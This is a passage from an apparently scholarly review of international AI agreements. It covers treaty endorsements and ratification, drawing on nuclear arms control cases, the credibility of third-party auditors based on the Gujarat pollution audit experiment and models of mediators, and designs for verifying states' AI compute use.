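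If he backed 90 per cent of bad deals, he would approve 54 of the 60, and her confidence after his approval would be 40 out of 94, or 43 per cent, so she would still vote no. Given her initial confidence, his approval can change her vote only if he backs fewer than two thirds of bad deals.

Some endorsements lower confidence in a deal. If a chip exporter tended to back AI agreements with weak rules, and so approved 80 per cent of bad deals but only 40 per cent of good ones, its support would lower a senator's estimate of the chance that a deal is good from 55 per cent to 38 per cent.

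### When a hawk's silence sinks a deal

A senator who is 55 per cent confident that a deal is good would ratify it without any advice. Suppose she can also hear from a retired general who backs 70 per cent of good deals and no bad ones. His approval would make her certain that the deal was good, but he gives it only 38.5 per cent of the time (70 per cent of 55). If he says nothing, her confidence falls to 27 per cent and she votes no, because he stays silent on 61.5 of every 100 such deals and 45 of those are bad. The general's availability therefore cuts the chance of ratification from 100 to 38.5 per cent.

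The senator is better off following the general than ratifying every deal. Her 50 per cent requirement implies that a bad deal does as much harm as a good one does good, so ratifying all 100 deals would give her 55 gains and 45 losses, a net gain of 10. Following the general gives her a net gain of 38.5. Those who wanted the agreement lose, including a foreign government that would have kept its word in the 16.5 cases where the general was too cautious.

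Such an adviser can lower the chance of ratification only when the ratifier would otherwise have said yes. If the senator started above 77 per cent, she would ratify whether or not the general approved. If she started below 50, she would have voted no without him, so any approval he gave would help. A government with a narrow majority for its treaty might therefore do better without the general's opinion, while one that is a few votes short should seek it.

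### Why a dovish president needs a hawk

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) ask who needs endorsers most. They argue that a more dovish president could have made Richard Nixon's trip to China, despite the saying that only Nixon, a known anti-communist, could go. That president would have had to concede more to win support at home, and they call the difference a ratification premium.

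Their model describes a country that puts a share *m* of its resources into its armed forces and consumes the rest. Its rival puts in *m*<sub>F</sub>. The two compete for something both want, and the country's part of it depends on its share of their combined military effort. A politician in that country gets

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *m*<sub>F</sub>),

where *g* measures how much he or she cares about the contest compared with consumption. Hawks have a higher *g*. The president and an expert in the legislature know whether the rival will keep its promises. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides ratification, does not.

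Suppose both countries now spend 25 per cent of their resources on arms and a treaty would cut this to 10 per cent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 25. The formula gives these payoffs:

| | No treaty | Both cut | Only the home country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| President with *g* = 1 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Dovish president with *g* = 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

The president with *g* = 1 signs only if he knows that the rival will comply, so his signature is good evidence that the treaty is safe. The dove wants to spend less on arms and prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, so the legislator learns nothing from her signature. A legislator who also has *g* = 1 needs at least a 30 per cent chance of compliance to ratify. If he initially sees only a 20 per cent chance, he will ratify the first president's treaty but reject an identical one from the dove.

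The expert can close this gap by endorsing the dove's treaty, because Kreps and colleagues assume that he would never back a treaty he knew the rival would break. But legislators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and such an expert may withhold his approval from a safe treaty that cuts more than he likes. The dove can then propose smaller cuts that he will endorse, which are sure to pass, or propose deeper ones without him and risk defeat. The legislature has to reject some unendorsed treaties, even though some are good, because a dove would send it bad ones too if it always accepted them.

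### How a bought endorsement can still be informative

The president can also win the expert over with a side payment, a concession on something outside the treaty. Kreps and colleagues find that this need not discredit the expert's opinion, as payment can an auditor's, provided the legislature can see what the president conceded.

Suppose the expert thinks a treaty's cuts are too deep, so he dislikes it by 2 if the rival will comply and by 7 if it will cheat, and he knows which it will do. If the treaty is safe, meaning the rival will comply, the president can win him over with a concession worth 2. If it is unsafe, the president would have to offer 7. Legislators who see the expert settle for 2 can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe, whereas they would have been right to worry if he had held out for 7. A president with a safe treaty would have to concede more to win over the pivotal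 legislator directly, because the offer would have to be so large that a president with an unsafe treaty would not match it.

The inference fails if part of the payment is secret, because an expert who received 7 can then look like one who settled for 2. Legislators also need to know how much he disliked the treaty to begin with. In the model, wanting to deny the president a victory has the same effect as being more hawkish, which is to raise the payment he requires. If legislators were unsure how partisan he was, they could not tell whether a payment of 7 meant that the treaty was dangerous or that it was safe and he was a stubborn opponent. The model avoids this problem by assuming they know his preferences. That is a generous assumption in a polarised Senate, though perhaps not an absurd one for a senator with a twenty-year voting record.

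### What four presidents paid

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear treaties. Each pair has one treaty from a Republican president and one from a Democrat.

| Treaty | President | Main concession at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Nixon | A new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway | Both passed 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | About 4 per cent growth in the defence budget instead of 3 | Withdrawn without a vote |
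| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost none | Passed with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Passed 71–26 |

An endorser can be hard to find, as Jimmy Carter learned with SALT II. Just after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote to Carter's national security adviser that the administration had to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Carter's staff hoped for the support of Henry Jackson, a leading Democratic hawk, and put one of his protégés on the negotiating team. The protégé resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaty, but he was planning to run for president and came out against SALT II.

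That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia with a strong reputation on defence. A fellow senator explained that most senators had no time to master the subject and looked for someone they could trust. Nunn said he would support the treaty if Carter raised the defence budget by 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of around 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would have ratified it in the second half of August.

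Nunn does not fit the model perfectly. Kreps and colleagues use voting records to place politicians on a scale from dove to hawk, and he falls slightly to the dovish side of the pivotal senator. In the model, an expert in that position would endorse any safe treaty the Senate could accept, without being offered anything in return. The scale covers politics in general, so it may understate how hawkish he was on defence.

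Barack Obama needed at least nine Republican votes to ratify New START. Because Republicans looked to Senator Jon Kyl for guidance, the administration contacted him at least thirty times. It promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation in May 2010 and another $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in November. But Kyl then withdrew his support. The administration left its offer in place and found other backers: Senator Bob Corker, also a conservative, and former secretaries of state from the five previous Republican administrations.

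This history fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler one. Some senators may have wanted the modernisation for its own sake and voted for the treaty to get it, whatever Corker or the former secretaries said. Kreps and colleagues allow that a side payment might benefit other legislators, but they solve the model assuming it doesn't. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a trusted hawk endorsed a treaty and the other senators gained nothing from the bargain.

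The treaties in each pair also differed in ways other than who signed them. In 2010, after the war in Georgia, relations with Russia were worse than in 2002, and Republicans and Democrats were further apart. Of the fifteen major arms control treaties with Moscow that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate eventually approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

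The comparison between SORT and New START still counts against the idea that better verification wins votes. SORT had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an earlier treaty. Senator John Kerry called the lack of verification a gaping hole, but the Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen verification and then approved the treaty without opposition. New START contained a new inspection system, which gave senators more to examine and object to. Michael McFaul, who worked on the treaty in the White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

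### Who the audience is

The endorsers in these cases were speaking mainly to senators. In December 2010, just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent nothing at all. This suggests that few voters were following the treaty closely enough to be swayed by an argument between experts. However, the survey did not test whether hearing that a general or a former secretary of state backed the treaty would have changed anyone's mind. An experiment could do so by telling randomly chosen people about different endorsers, including ones they would expect to oppose the deal.

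AI may attract more attention than New START did, and it involves more companies. Kreps and colleagues think their argument suits arms control partly because few interest groups take part, and they cite research by Milner and Dustin Tingley on what happens when more do. In trade, lobbies inform Congress themselves, so the president has less of an information advantage, but more people want something in return. An AI agreement would probably resemble trade, because the laboratories and chip makers know a great deal about whether a compute threshold would work and stand to gain or lose billions from it.

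AI companies' approval of an agreement is hard to interpret. If a leading laboratory backs a cap on the size of training runs, it may be accepting a sacrifice because it thinks the danger is serious, or it may be glad to stop smaller rivals from catching up. Senators would learn more from the approval of a company that would clearly lose money under the agreement.

The concessions used to win a hawk's endorsement could also cause problems. Nuclear treaties usually covered one kind of weapon, so presidents could compensate hawks with another. Neither the Soviet Union nor, later, Russia seems to have objected to what Carter and Obama promised. In AI, the obvious concession would be more government computing power for defence, but the same chips could be used for a secret training run. In Gan's model, faster growth in computing power shortens the response window, so a promise that won over an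 American hawk could leave China less willing to stay in the deal. More money for the intelligence services that watch for undeclared data centres would be a safer concession, since it would please the hawk and improve verification.

A president who would have to make too many concessions to win ratification can use an executive agreement instead, which does not need two thirds of the Senate. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to increase the concessions Democratic presidents must make and to push them towards executive agreements. These presidents would still need endorsers if Congress had to pass laws obliging companies to declare their training runs, but the endorsers would have to bring fewer votes.

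### Signatures from other governments

A foreign government can endorse a treaty by signing it. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) argue that when several well-informed governments publicly sign, they signal to those who could block ratification at home that the issue is important. They model this as a two-level signalling game and test it on 126 international environmental agreements. They find that states are more likely to ratify when the signatories include countries that know a lot in general or about the particular issue.

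Signatures from several governments can persuade a legislator when one would not, provided the governments judge the treaty separately. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a treaty deals with an important problem, and that each informed government signs 80 per cent of treaties that do and 50 per cent of those that don't. One signature raises her estimate to 52 per cent, two raise it to 63 per cent and three to 73 per cent. But if the second and third governments simply follow the first, her estimate should stay at 52 per cent.

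The same pattern could appear for other reasons. Well-informed governments may prefer treaties that are well drafted and cheap to carry out, which legislatures would have ratified anyway. These governments also tend to be rich, and may press poorer signatories to follow. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but are unlikely to remove them, because nobody can directly observe how easily a treaty would have been ratified without those signatures.

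A government's own signature also seems to matter. A working paper by Nazarova, Di Maria and Lazarova (2024), *Signing as Signalling in International Environmental Agreements*, covers 52 agreements and 203 countries between 1975 and 2017. It finds that signing significantly raises the probability of ratification, contrary to the usual view that signatures mean little. But an executive is more likely to sign when it already expects its legislature to agree, so signing and ratification would probably be correlated even if the signature persuaded nobody.

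Environmental treaties are also open to many countries, whereas most people imagine an AI agreement between two. If an American senator thinks, like Dodge and Hochberg, that China would sign in order to cheat, she will learn little from China's signature about whether the deal is safe. Endorsements from Britain, Japan or South Korea might be more convincing, especially if their own experts had examined the verification plan. But these allies would also have interests at stake, and those that fear abandonment may judge a deal with Beijing differently from those that fear an uncontrolled race.

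### When publicity removes a reason to try

In all these cases, new information leads a ratifier to accept or reject a deal. Publishing information can also change what leaders do after they join. Melnick (2025), in *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, studies agreements in which governments state what they are willing to contribute and an international organisation publishes these pledges, roughly as in the Paris climate agreement. He finds that publication can reduce governments' contributions.

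In his model, some leaders are competent, meaning they can contribute easily, and others are not. Voters prefer competent leaders but cannot tell who they are. They see only a rough measure of results, which depends partly on luck. Each leader works harder than he otherwise would because good results make him look competent and help him stay in office.

Suppose a leader's cost of effort *a* is θ*a*²/2 and each unit of effort brings him a direct benefit of 1. If he ignored elections, he would choose effort 1/θ, which is 0.8 for a competent leader with θ = 1.25 and 0.2 for an incompetent one with θ = 5. If each unit of effort also improves his election prospects by an amount worth 0.1 to him, the competent leader's effort rises to 0.88 and the incompetent leader's to 0.22.

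Under the agreement, leaders report their type and the organisation publishes it. When they report truthfully, voters no longer need to judge competence from results. With equal numbers of both types and one plausible setting for how much voters care about other issues, a competent leader has a 62.5 per cent chance of re-election and an incompetent one 37.5 per cent, whatever they do. The extra effort no longer wins votes, so leaders return to effort levels of 0.8 and 0.2, and total effort falls by about 9 per cent.

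Leaders tell the truth about their competence only if they do not value office too highly. Otherwise an incompetent leader would claim to be competent and accept a more demanding target to improve his chances of staying in office. Incompetent leaders also have little reason to join unless voters care more about other issues. Melnick concludes that such agreements are likely to attract wide membership only when the issue matters little at home. That would be discouraging for AI if public concern keeps growing.

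In the earlier models, the published information is about whether the treaty is safe. A senator who is unsure may have to reject it, so an endorsement that removes her doubt can make a deal possible. In Melnick's model, the information is about how good the leader is. Voters' uncertainty about this gives him a reason to work, so a public report that resolves it takes away part of his motive to contribute.

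Melnick offers a model without data, and he deliberately leaves out the main benefit publication might have in AI. He assumes that one country's effort does not change the value of another's, so no leader does more when he learns that others will do their part. In the trust dilemma, a state complies because it has that reassurance. The voters in his model also ignore broken promises. If they punished a leader for promising more than he delivered, publishing the promise could increase his effort.

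His result applies most directly to public ratings of how committed each government is to AI safety. A favourable rating would let a government get political credit before it had inspected any data centres. If what governments had done was published instead, such as how many data centres they opened to inspectors and how many chip-hours they accounted for, they would still have to prove their commitment to voters at the next election. These figures would also give the other country's legislature better evidence than a rating, as long as legislators trusted the people who did the counting.

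## When can a third-party auditor be believed?

A government usually cannot check an auditor's report on a rival's data centres for itself, so it has to ask what the auditor would have gained or lost by reporting something else. That depends on who chose the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the work. The best evidence on these questions comes from a study of factories in western India.

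### Polluters who hired their own auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

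On paper, the old system barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban firms that filed false reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Judging by prices, many seem to have done so, and some auditors probably took no readings at all. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

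The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and picked about half at random for the new arrangement, which made four changes:

- A lottery chose the auditor, instead of the factory.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
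- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited some factories under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

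The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Under the old one, about 56 per cent of readings were really within the limit and auditors reported about 85 per cent as within it, so a clean reading was right roughly two times in three. Under the new one, the figures were about 62 and 67 per cent, and a clean reading was right about nine times in ten. (This calculation assumes that auditors never reported a clean factory as dirty.)

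Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing an inspectorate, because it suggests that an auditor's honesty depends a great deal on incentives.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect drops to 0.11 standard deviations.

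The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but everyone under the new arrangement got it at the same time.

### An auditor that a state can expel

Gujarat's auditors had the backing of a regulator that had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten in the year before the study. No one has comparable power over China or the United States. Even in Gujarat, about 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a typical year, although the regulator could close them for it, and the new arrangement did not change that share.

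Unlike a factory under the new rules, a state can expel its auditor. An inspectorate that expects to lose access if it reports a violation is in much the same position as an audit firm that expects to lose a client for doing so. An AI agreement could weaken this threat by counting expulsion as a violation, so that state A may resume its paused work as soon as state B expels the inspectors. B would then gain little from the expulsion beyond the time A takes to respond.

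The other changes are easier to copy. Both states could approve a pool of inspectors from other countries and assign them by lottery. They could pay several years' fees in advance into a fund that neither controls. A second team could repeat a random sample of the measurements.

The penalties would have to be much larger than in Gujarat, because a great power can offer an inspector far more than a factory can offer an auditor, or threaten the inspector's family. If a second team rechecks 20 per cent of reports and always recognises a false one, the penalty must be at least five times what the inspector gains by lying. Requiring several inspectors to agree would be safer. If B has a 30 per cent chance of corrupting any one inspector, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of corrupting all three in a team of three, provided that its chances with each are independent.

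A can also check the auditor's reports against its own intelligence. Suppose A's satellites give it good estimates of the power use at a few of B's data centres. A can compare these estimates with the auditor's figures without telling anyone which sites it can see. An auditor who wanted to lie safely would have to guess which sites those were. This check reveals nothing more about B, though it works only for things A can observe from outside.

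### Why a neutral auditor may be doubted

An auditor who owes nothing to B may still have a reason to mislead A. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, makes this argument about mediators who try to prevent wars. A mediator who cares only about peace will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, because both will then ask for less. Each side can work this out, so it ignores the warning.

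Suppose A can demand tough terms or mild ones from B. B always accepts mild terms. It rejects tough ones 20 per cent of the time if it is soft and 80 per cent if it is firm, and only the mediator knows which it is. A will demand tough terms if it believes B is soft. The mediator loses 10 if talks break down and gains *v* if A gets tough terms, so *v* measures how far the mediator favours A.

| What the mediator knows | Payoff from telling A the truth | Payoff from lying | Truth is at least as good when |
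|---|---|---|---|
| B is soft | 0.8*v* − 2 | 0 | *v* is 2.5 or more |
| B is firm | 0 | 0.2*v* − 8 | *v* is 40 or less |

A learns nothing from a neutral mediator (one with a *v* of zero), who always says that B is firm, or from a fanatical supporter of A, who always says that B is soft. A can believe a mediator who moderately favours A, because that mediator would have encouraged A to ask for more if that had been safe.

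Kydd illustrates the argument with two crises. In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain and they did not believe him. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo, after Russian officials had told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, and the bombing may have influenced Milosevic more than the Russian warnings did.

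An auditor can have a conflict of interest similar to that of Kydd's mediators, although they talk about willingness to fight rather than compliance. An inspectorate that wants above all to keep an agreement alive has a reason to overlook a violation, because reporting it might end the agreement. A would be right to doubt that inspectorate's assurances, even if the inspectorate were neutral. A would have more reason to believe an auditor that shared its fear of being cheated, but B would suspect that auditor of raising false alarms.

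An AI agreement needs both sides' confidence, so bias is less attractive than the Kosovo case suggests. Kydd's later article *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that mediators who favour one side are ineffective, and so are those who want only cooperation. Mediators who don't value honesty for its own sake and deal with the parties only once can build trust only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and are not too averse to conflict. Wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. This favours a permanent inspectorate over a single mission, because a permanent body needs its future reports to be believed.

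An auditor's credibility may also depend on its inspectors' home countries. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators face greater political consequences for deception because journalists are more likely to expose it. This would probably help less in a secret data centre, where journalists have little information.

### One inspectorate or two national auditors?

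If neither side fully trusts a neutral body, each could appoint its own auditor to examine the same evidence. The auditors would be biased in opposite directions, so their agreement could be very informative.

Suppose B is cheating in 100 of 1,000 cases. A's auditor catches 90 per cent of violations but also accuses 20 per cent of compliant states. B's auditor never accuses a compliant state and confirms only 30 per cent of the violations that A's auditor finds.

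| What the auditors report | Cases in 1,000 | Share with a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear B | 730 | 1% |
| Only A's auditor accuses B | 243 | 26% |
| Both accuse B | 27 | 100% |

When the auditors agree, A can be almost certain of the answer. But they disagree in about a quarter of all cases, including 63 of the 100 real violations. Someone else would have to settle those cases, and a neutral inspectorate could concentrate on them.

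The arrangement also puts B's security at risk, because A's auditor would see B's records and then go home to A. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure makes states refuse inspections.

A joint team, in which experts from both countries visit together and sign one report, can leak information in the same way. The signature of A's expert would help convince A, but the members might agree on vague wording to hide a dispute that separate reports would reveal. A reasonable compromise might be a neutral inspectorate with one observer from each side. The observers would watch the inspectors work and could record a dissent, but could not read B's files or take anything away.

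### How withholding information can draw out the truth

A state may tell an auditor more if the auditor promises to limit what it passes on to the state's rival. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses two states that dispute a prize. Each state is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. Both report privately to a mediator, who proposes a division of the prize but cannot enforce it. If either state rejects the proposal, they fight, and war destroys part of the prize.

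Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, use a version with simple numbers. The prize is worth 100, but only 70 of it survives a war. Two equal states would share the 70, while a strong one would take all of it from a weak one. If each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state expects 52.5 from fighting, so it will not accept half the prize without learning more about its rival. The mediator does best by following these rules:

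| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong state five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise gives up |

A strong state that receives a 50–50 proposal does not know whether its rival is weak, but there is a three in seven chance that it is. At those odds, fighting is worth exactly 50 on average, the same as the proposal offers, so the strong state loses nothing on average by accepting. If everyone reports honestly and accepts, war happens only when two strong states meet and the mediator gives up, and the chance of peace is 87.5 per cent.

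If the mediator must instead publish both reports, a strong state will insist on 70 whenever its rival admits to being weak. An honest weak state gets 50 from a weak rival and 30 from a strong one, or 40 on average. If it pretends to be strong, it gets 70 from a weak rival, and against a strong one it gets 50 if the mediator proposes a deal and nothing if there is a war. Weak states will be honest only if the mediator gives up at least 80 per cent of the time when both claim strength, which lowers the overall chance of peace to 80 per cent. A weak state loses less by admitting weakness when reports are confidential, so the mediator can deter bluffing with fewer wars.

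Hörner and colleagues find that this mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator who could impose a settlement. But the mediator must be willing to give up, because one who kept looking for a deal after both sides had claimed to be strong would encourage weak states to bluff. Hörner and colleagues also note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation when each state was hiding its own cost of war instead of its strength. The argument therefore seems to suit hidden AI capabilities better than hidden resolve.

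### What happened when students tried it

Casella and colleagues tested the theory on 144 participants, mostly students, with a computer as the mediator. When strong and weak players were equally common, weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when they wrote directly to their opponent. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than when players wrote to each other directly.

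One reason is that the best rules work only if nobody lies. If 10 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal can expect 50.3 from fighting and should reject it. If every strong player did so, the chance of peace would fall from 87.5 to about 53 per cent, although each would gain almost nothing by fighting. The real players rejected fewer proposals than the theory predicts when some people lie, but they still rejected enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.

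A more cautious mediator could leave a margin for error by proposing 50–50 to unequal rivals only a quarter of the time and giving up 60 per cent of the time when both claim to be strong. If all reports were honest, the chance of peace would be 85 per cent, slightly below the best possible. Even if 10 per cent of weak players lied, a strong player would still do better to accept a 50–50 proposal. Casella and colleagues did not test these rules, but they call for mechanisms that still work when behaviour departs slightly from the theory.

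### What an auditor should report

In an AI agreement, an auditor could examine detailed records and tell A only whether B had kept to the compute threshold. B could then let the auditor see that its systems were weak without revealing this to A. That would remove part of an unarmed state's reason for refusing inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

The auditor should be vague only about capabilities. Hörner's mediator can hide a state's weakness because the aim is to get a proposal accepted, but an auditor who hid violations would be useless. The auditor also needs a third verdict, that it could not confirm compliance. Otherwise, B could withhold records and still hope to be cleared, much as a weak state could bluff a mediator who never gave up.

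Short verdicts make it harder to check the auditor. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could catch false reports because they could compare the reported pollution readings with their own. An AI inspectorate could keep its measurements under seal and give them to a second team, which would repeat some of the measurements and tell A only whether the results matched. More people would see B's secrets, but A would not. Hardware and cryptographic checks might reduce how much A has to take on trust, but someone would still have to examine the equipment.

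Letting the auditor decide the response could create other problems. *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2022) models two countries that know more about their own circumstances than an international body does. When the body can enforce its decisions, the countries coordinate better, but they also spend more on costly signals to influence it, and they reveal no more information than they would without it. The model is about coordinating policies such as energy rules, not inspections, but it gives some reason to let an inspectorate establish the facts and leave the response to governments.

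### Auditors of American AI companies

The arrangements for auditing AI in late 2026 apply to companies. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September includes an external auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Illinois has an audit law.

The accord and the pledges do not legally protect an auditor's independence, because a company can end the arrangement. A statute is harder to escape, but requiring an audit does not make the auditor independent. Gujarat's factories had to undergo audits from 1996, and their auditors still depended on them for work. The Illinois law should therefore be judged by who selects the auditor, who sets the fee and whether anyone repeats the tests.

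Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help outsiders learn of new systems sooner. These evaluators might also come to share the company's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging because auditors there became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator might spend every working day with the same engineers.

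China could not use any of these arrangements to verify American conduct. A company's auditor examines only that company, and a state could carry out a forbidden training run in a government laboratory or at a site that no auditor knows about. China would also need a say in choosing the auditors and a right to receive their findings. Without these, it would expect an American auditor to clear American companies whether or not they had complied. It would be much more likely to believe an American auditor who accused an American company, because the auditor would have little reason to invent the accusation.

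Domestic audits could still help prepare for international ones. They would train people to measure large training runs, and they would show which records a company can disclose safely. They could also give the American government a reliable account of its own companies' work, which it would need before promising China anything on their behalf.

### Whom Americans would trust to oversee AI

The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 about who should oversee advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or more out of ten, and 48 per cent gave it a ten.

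They agreed much less about who should be in charge. When RAND asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to favour a multinational partnership. Those more worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended to prefer the American government or private firms.

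These answers give only modest support to an international inspectorate. Respondents chose who should run AI systems, not who should audit them, and someone might reasonably want an American operator and a foreign auditor. A public-private partnership need not involve another country. Sargent and colleagues suggest that the public may not accept non-American institutions until tensions with China ease, but an inspectorate would be most useful while the tensions last. It would help to know whether the same respondents would believe an international inspector who reported that China was complying, and whether an endorsement from an American general would change their minds.

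## Which verification designs give assurance at a price both sides will pay?

An auditor's verdict is easier to believe when it rests on measurements that neither state could have faked. Several research groups have designed systems to take such measurements in AI data centres. The models and cases so far suggest that a workable design has to pass five tests:

- It detects a violation while the other side can still respond.
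- It reveals little beyond whether the state complied.
- It costs each side less than the agreement is worth.
- It rarely accuses a state that has complied.
- Both governments trust its findings, and so do the legislators who must ratify the agreement.

A verification design that does well on one test often does badly on another. For example, sealed electronic records reveal much less than a visit by inspectors, but a senator would have to trust an engineer's judgment that they work.

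### One training run from declaration to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, traces a single user's request through a monitored data centre. The same steps can trace a training run. Suppose B has a data centre with 50,000 of the chips from the first section's example. B plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which will occupy 10,000 chips for 58 days, and says the other 40,000 will answer customers' questions.

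1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
2. B declares the run, giving its size, its dates and the chips it will use.
3. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, convert the traffic in and out of the servers into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a seal. Nobody can practically work back from it to the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. The hashes go to the verifier and B keeps the data.
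4. The verifier picks some hashes at random. B supplies the matching data to isolated computers inside its own data centre, which check the data against the hashes and rerun the work B says its chips were doing.
5. Some of these computers belong to B and some to the verifier. They release a verdict only if they agree on it.
6. If B cannot produce the data, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different result, the verifier investigates and can ask for an inspection.
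7. If B still cannot explain the result, A's government decides how to respond.

Now suppose B secretly uses 5,000 of the 40,000 chips for a second run of 10²⁵ FLOP. One in eight of the chips' records is then false. If each record covers an hour's work by 100 chips, rerunning 20 records takes 2,000 chip-hours, as much work as the 40,000 chips do in three minutes. There is a 93 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 is false. Even rerunning three records would give a 33 per cent chance of finding a false one, slightly more than deterrence requires in Gan's main example.

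Random checks are therefore cheap, provided that a rerun always exposes a false record. They must also happen before the hidden run ends. That run takes 58 days, so B could finish it if the verifier checked only at the end of each quarter.

Neither state would trust verification equipment that relied on chips the other had made. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious circuit by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

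His design therefore makes the two states share only parts simple enough for both to inspect. One is a fused-glass splitter, which sends the same light down two fibres. The verifier's tap sends its hashes through the splitter, so B receives an exact copy and can confirm that the tap is not sending anything else. Because the tap could still hide a message in the timing of the light pulses, B's own equipment receives the signal and retransmits it as new pulses. A second splitter then lets the verifier check that B has not altered the hashes.

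*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes recording all the traffic of a group of AI servers without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This produces raw evidence of how a state used its chips, but someone still has to work out whether the use was lawful.

Cankaya doubts that checking only the total amount of computation would stop covert development, so he wants records detailed enough to identify every piece of work a chip does. The reference agreement doesn't need that much detail. Such records would make the system useful for many other rules, but they would also contain far more of B's secrets.

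### Counting chips and sending inspectors

States need no new technology to declare their training runs and let inspectors visit. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately, and that wider access can often make up for technical methods that are not ready.

Inspectors can learn a lot from the cables connecting chips, without reading any software. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections can carry text answers to users but are too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Working alone, 128 chips would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. They think this design would require only minor changes to existing equipment.

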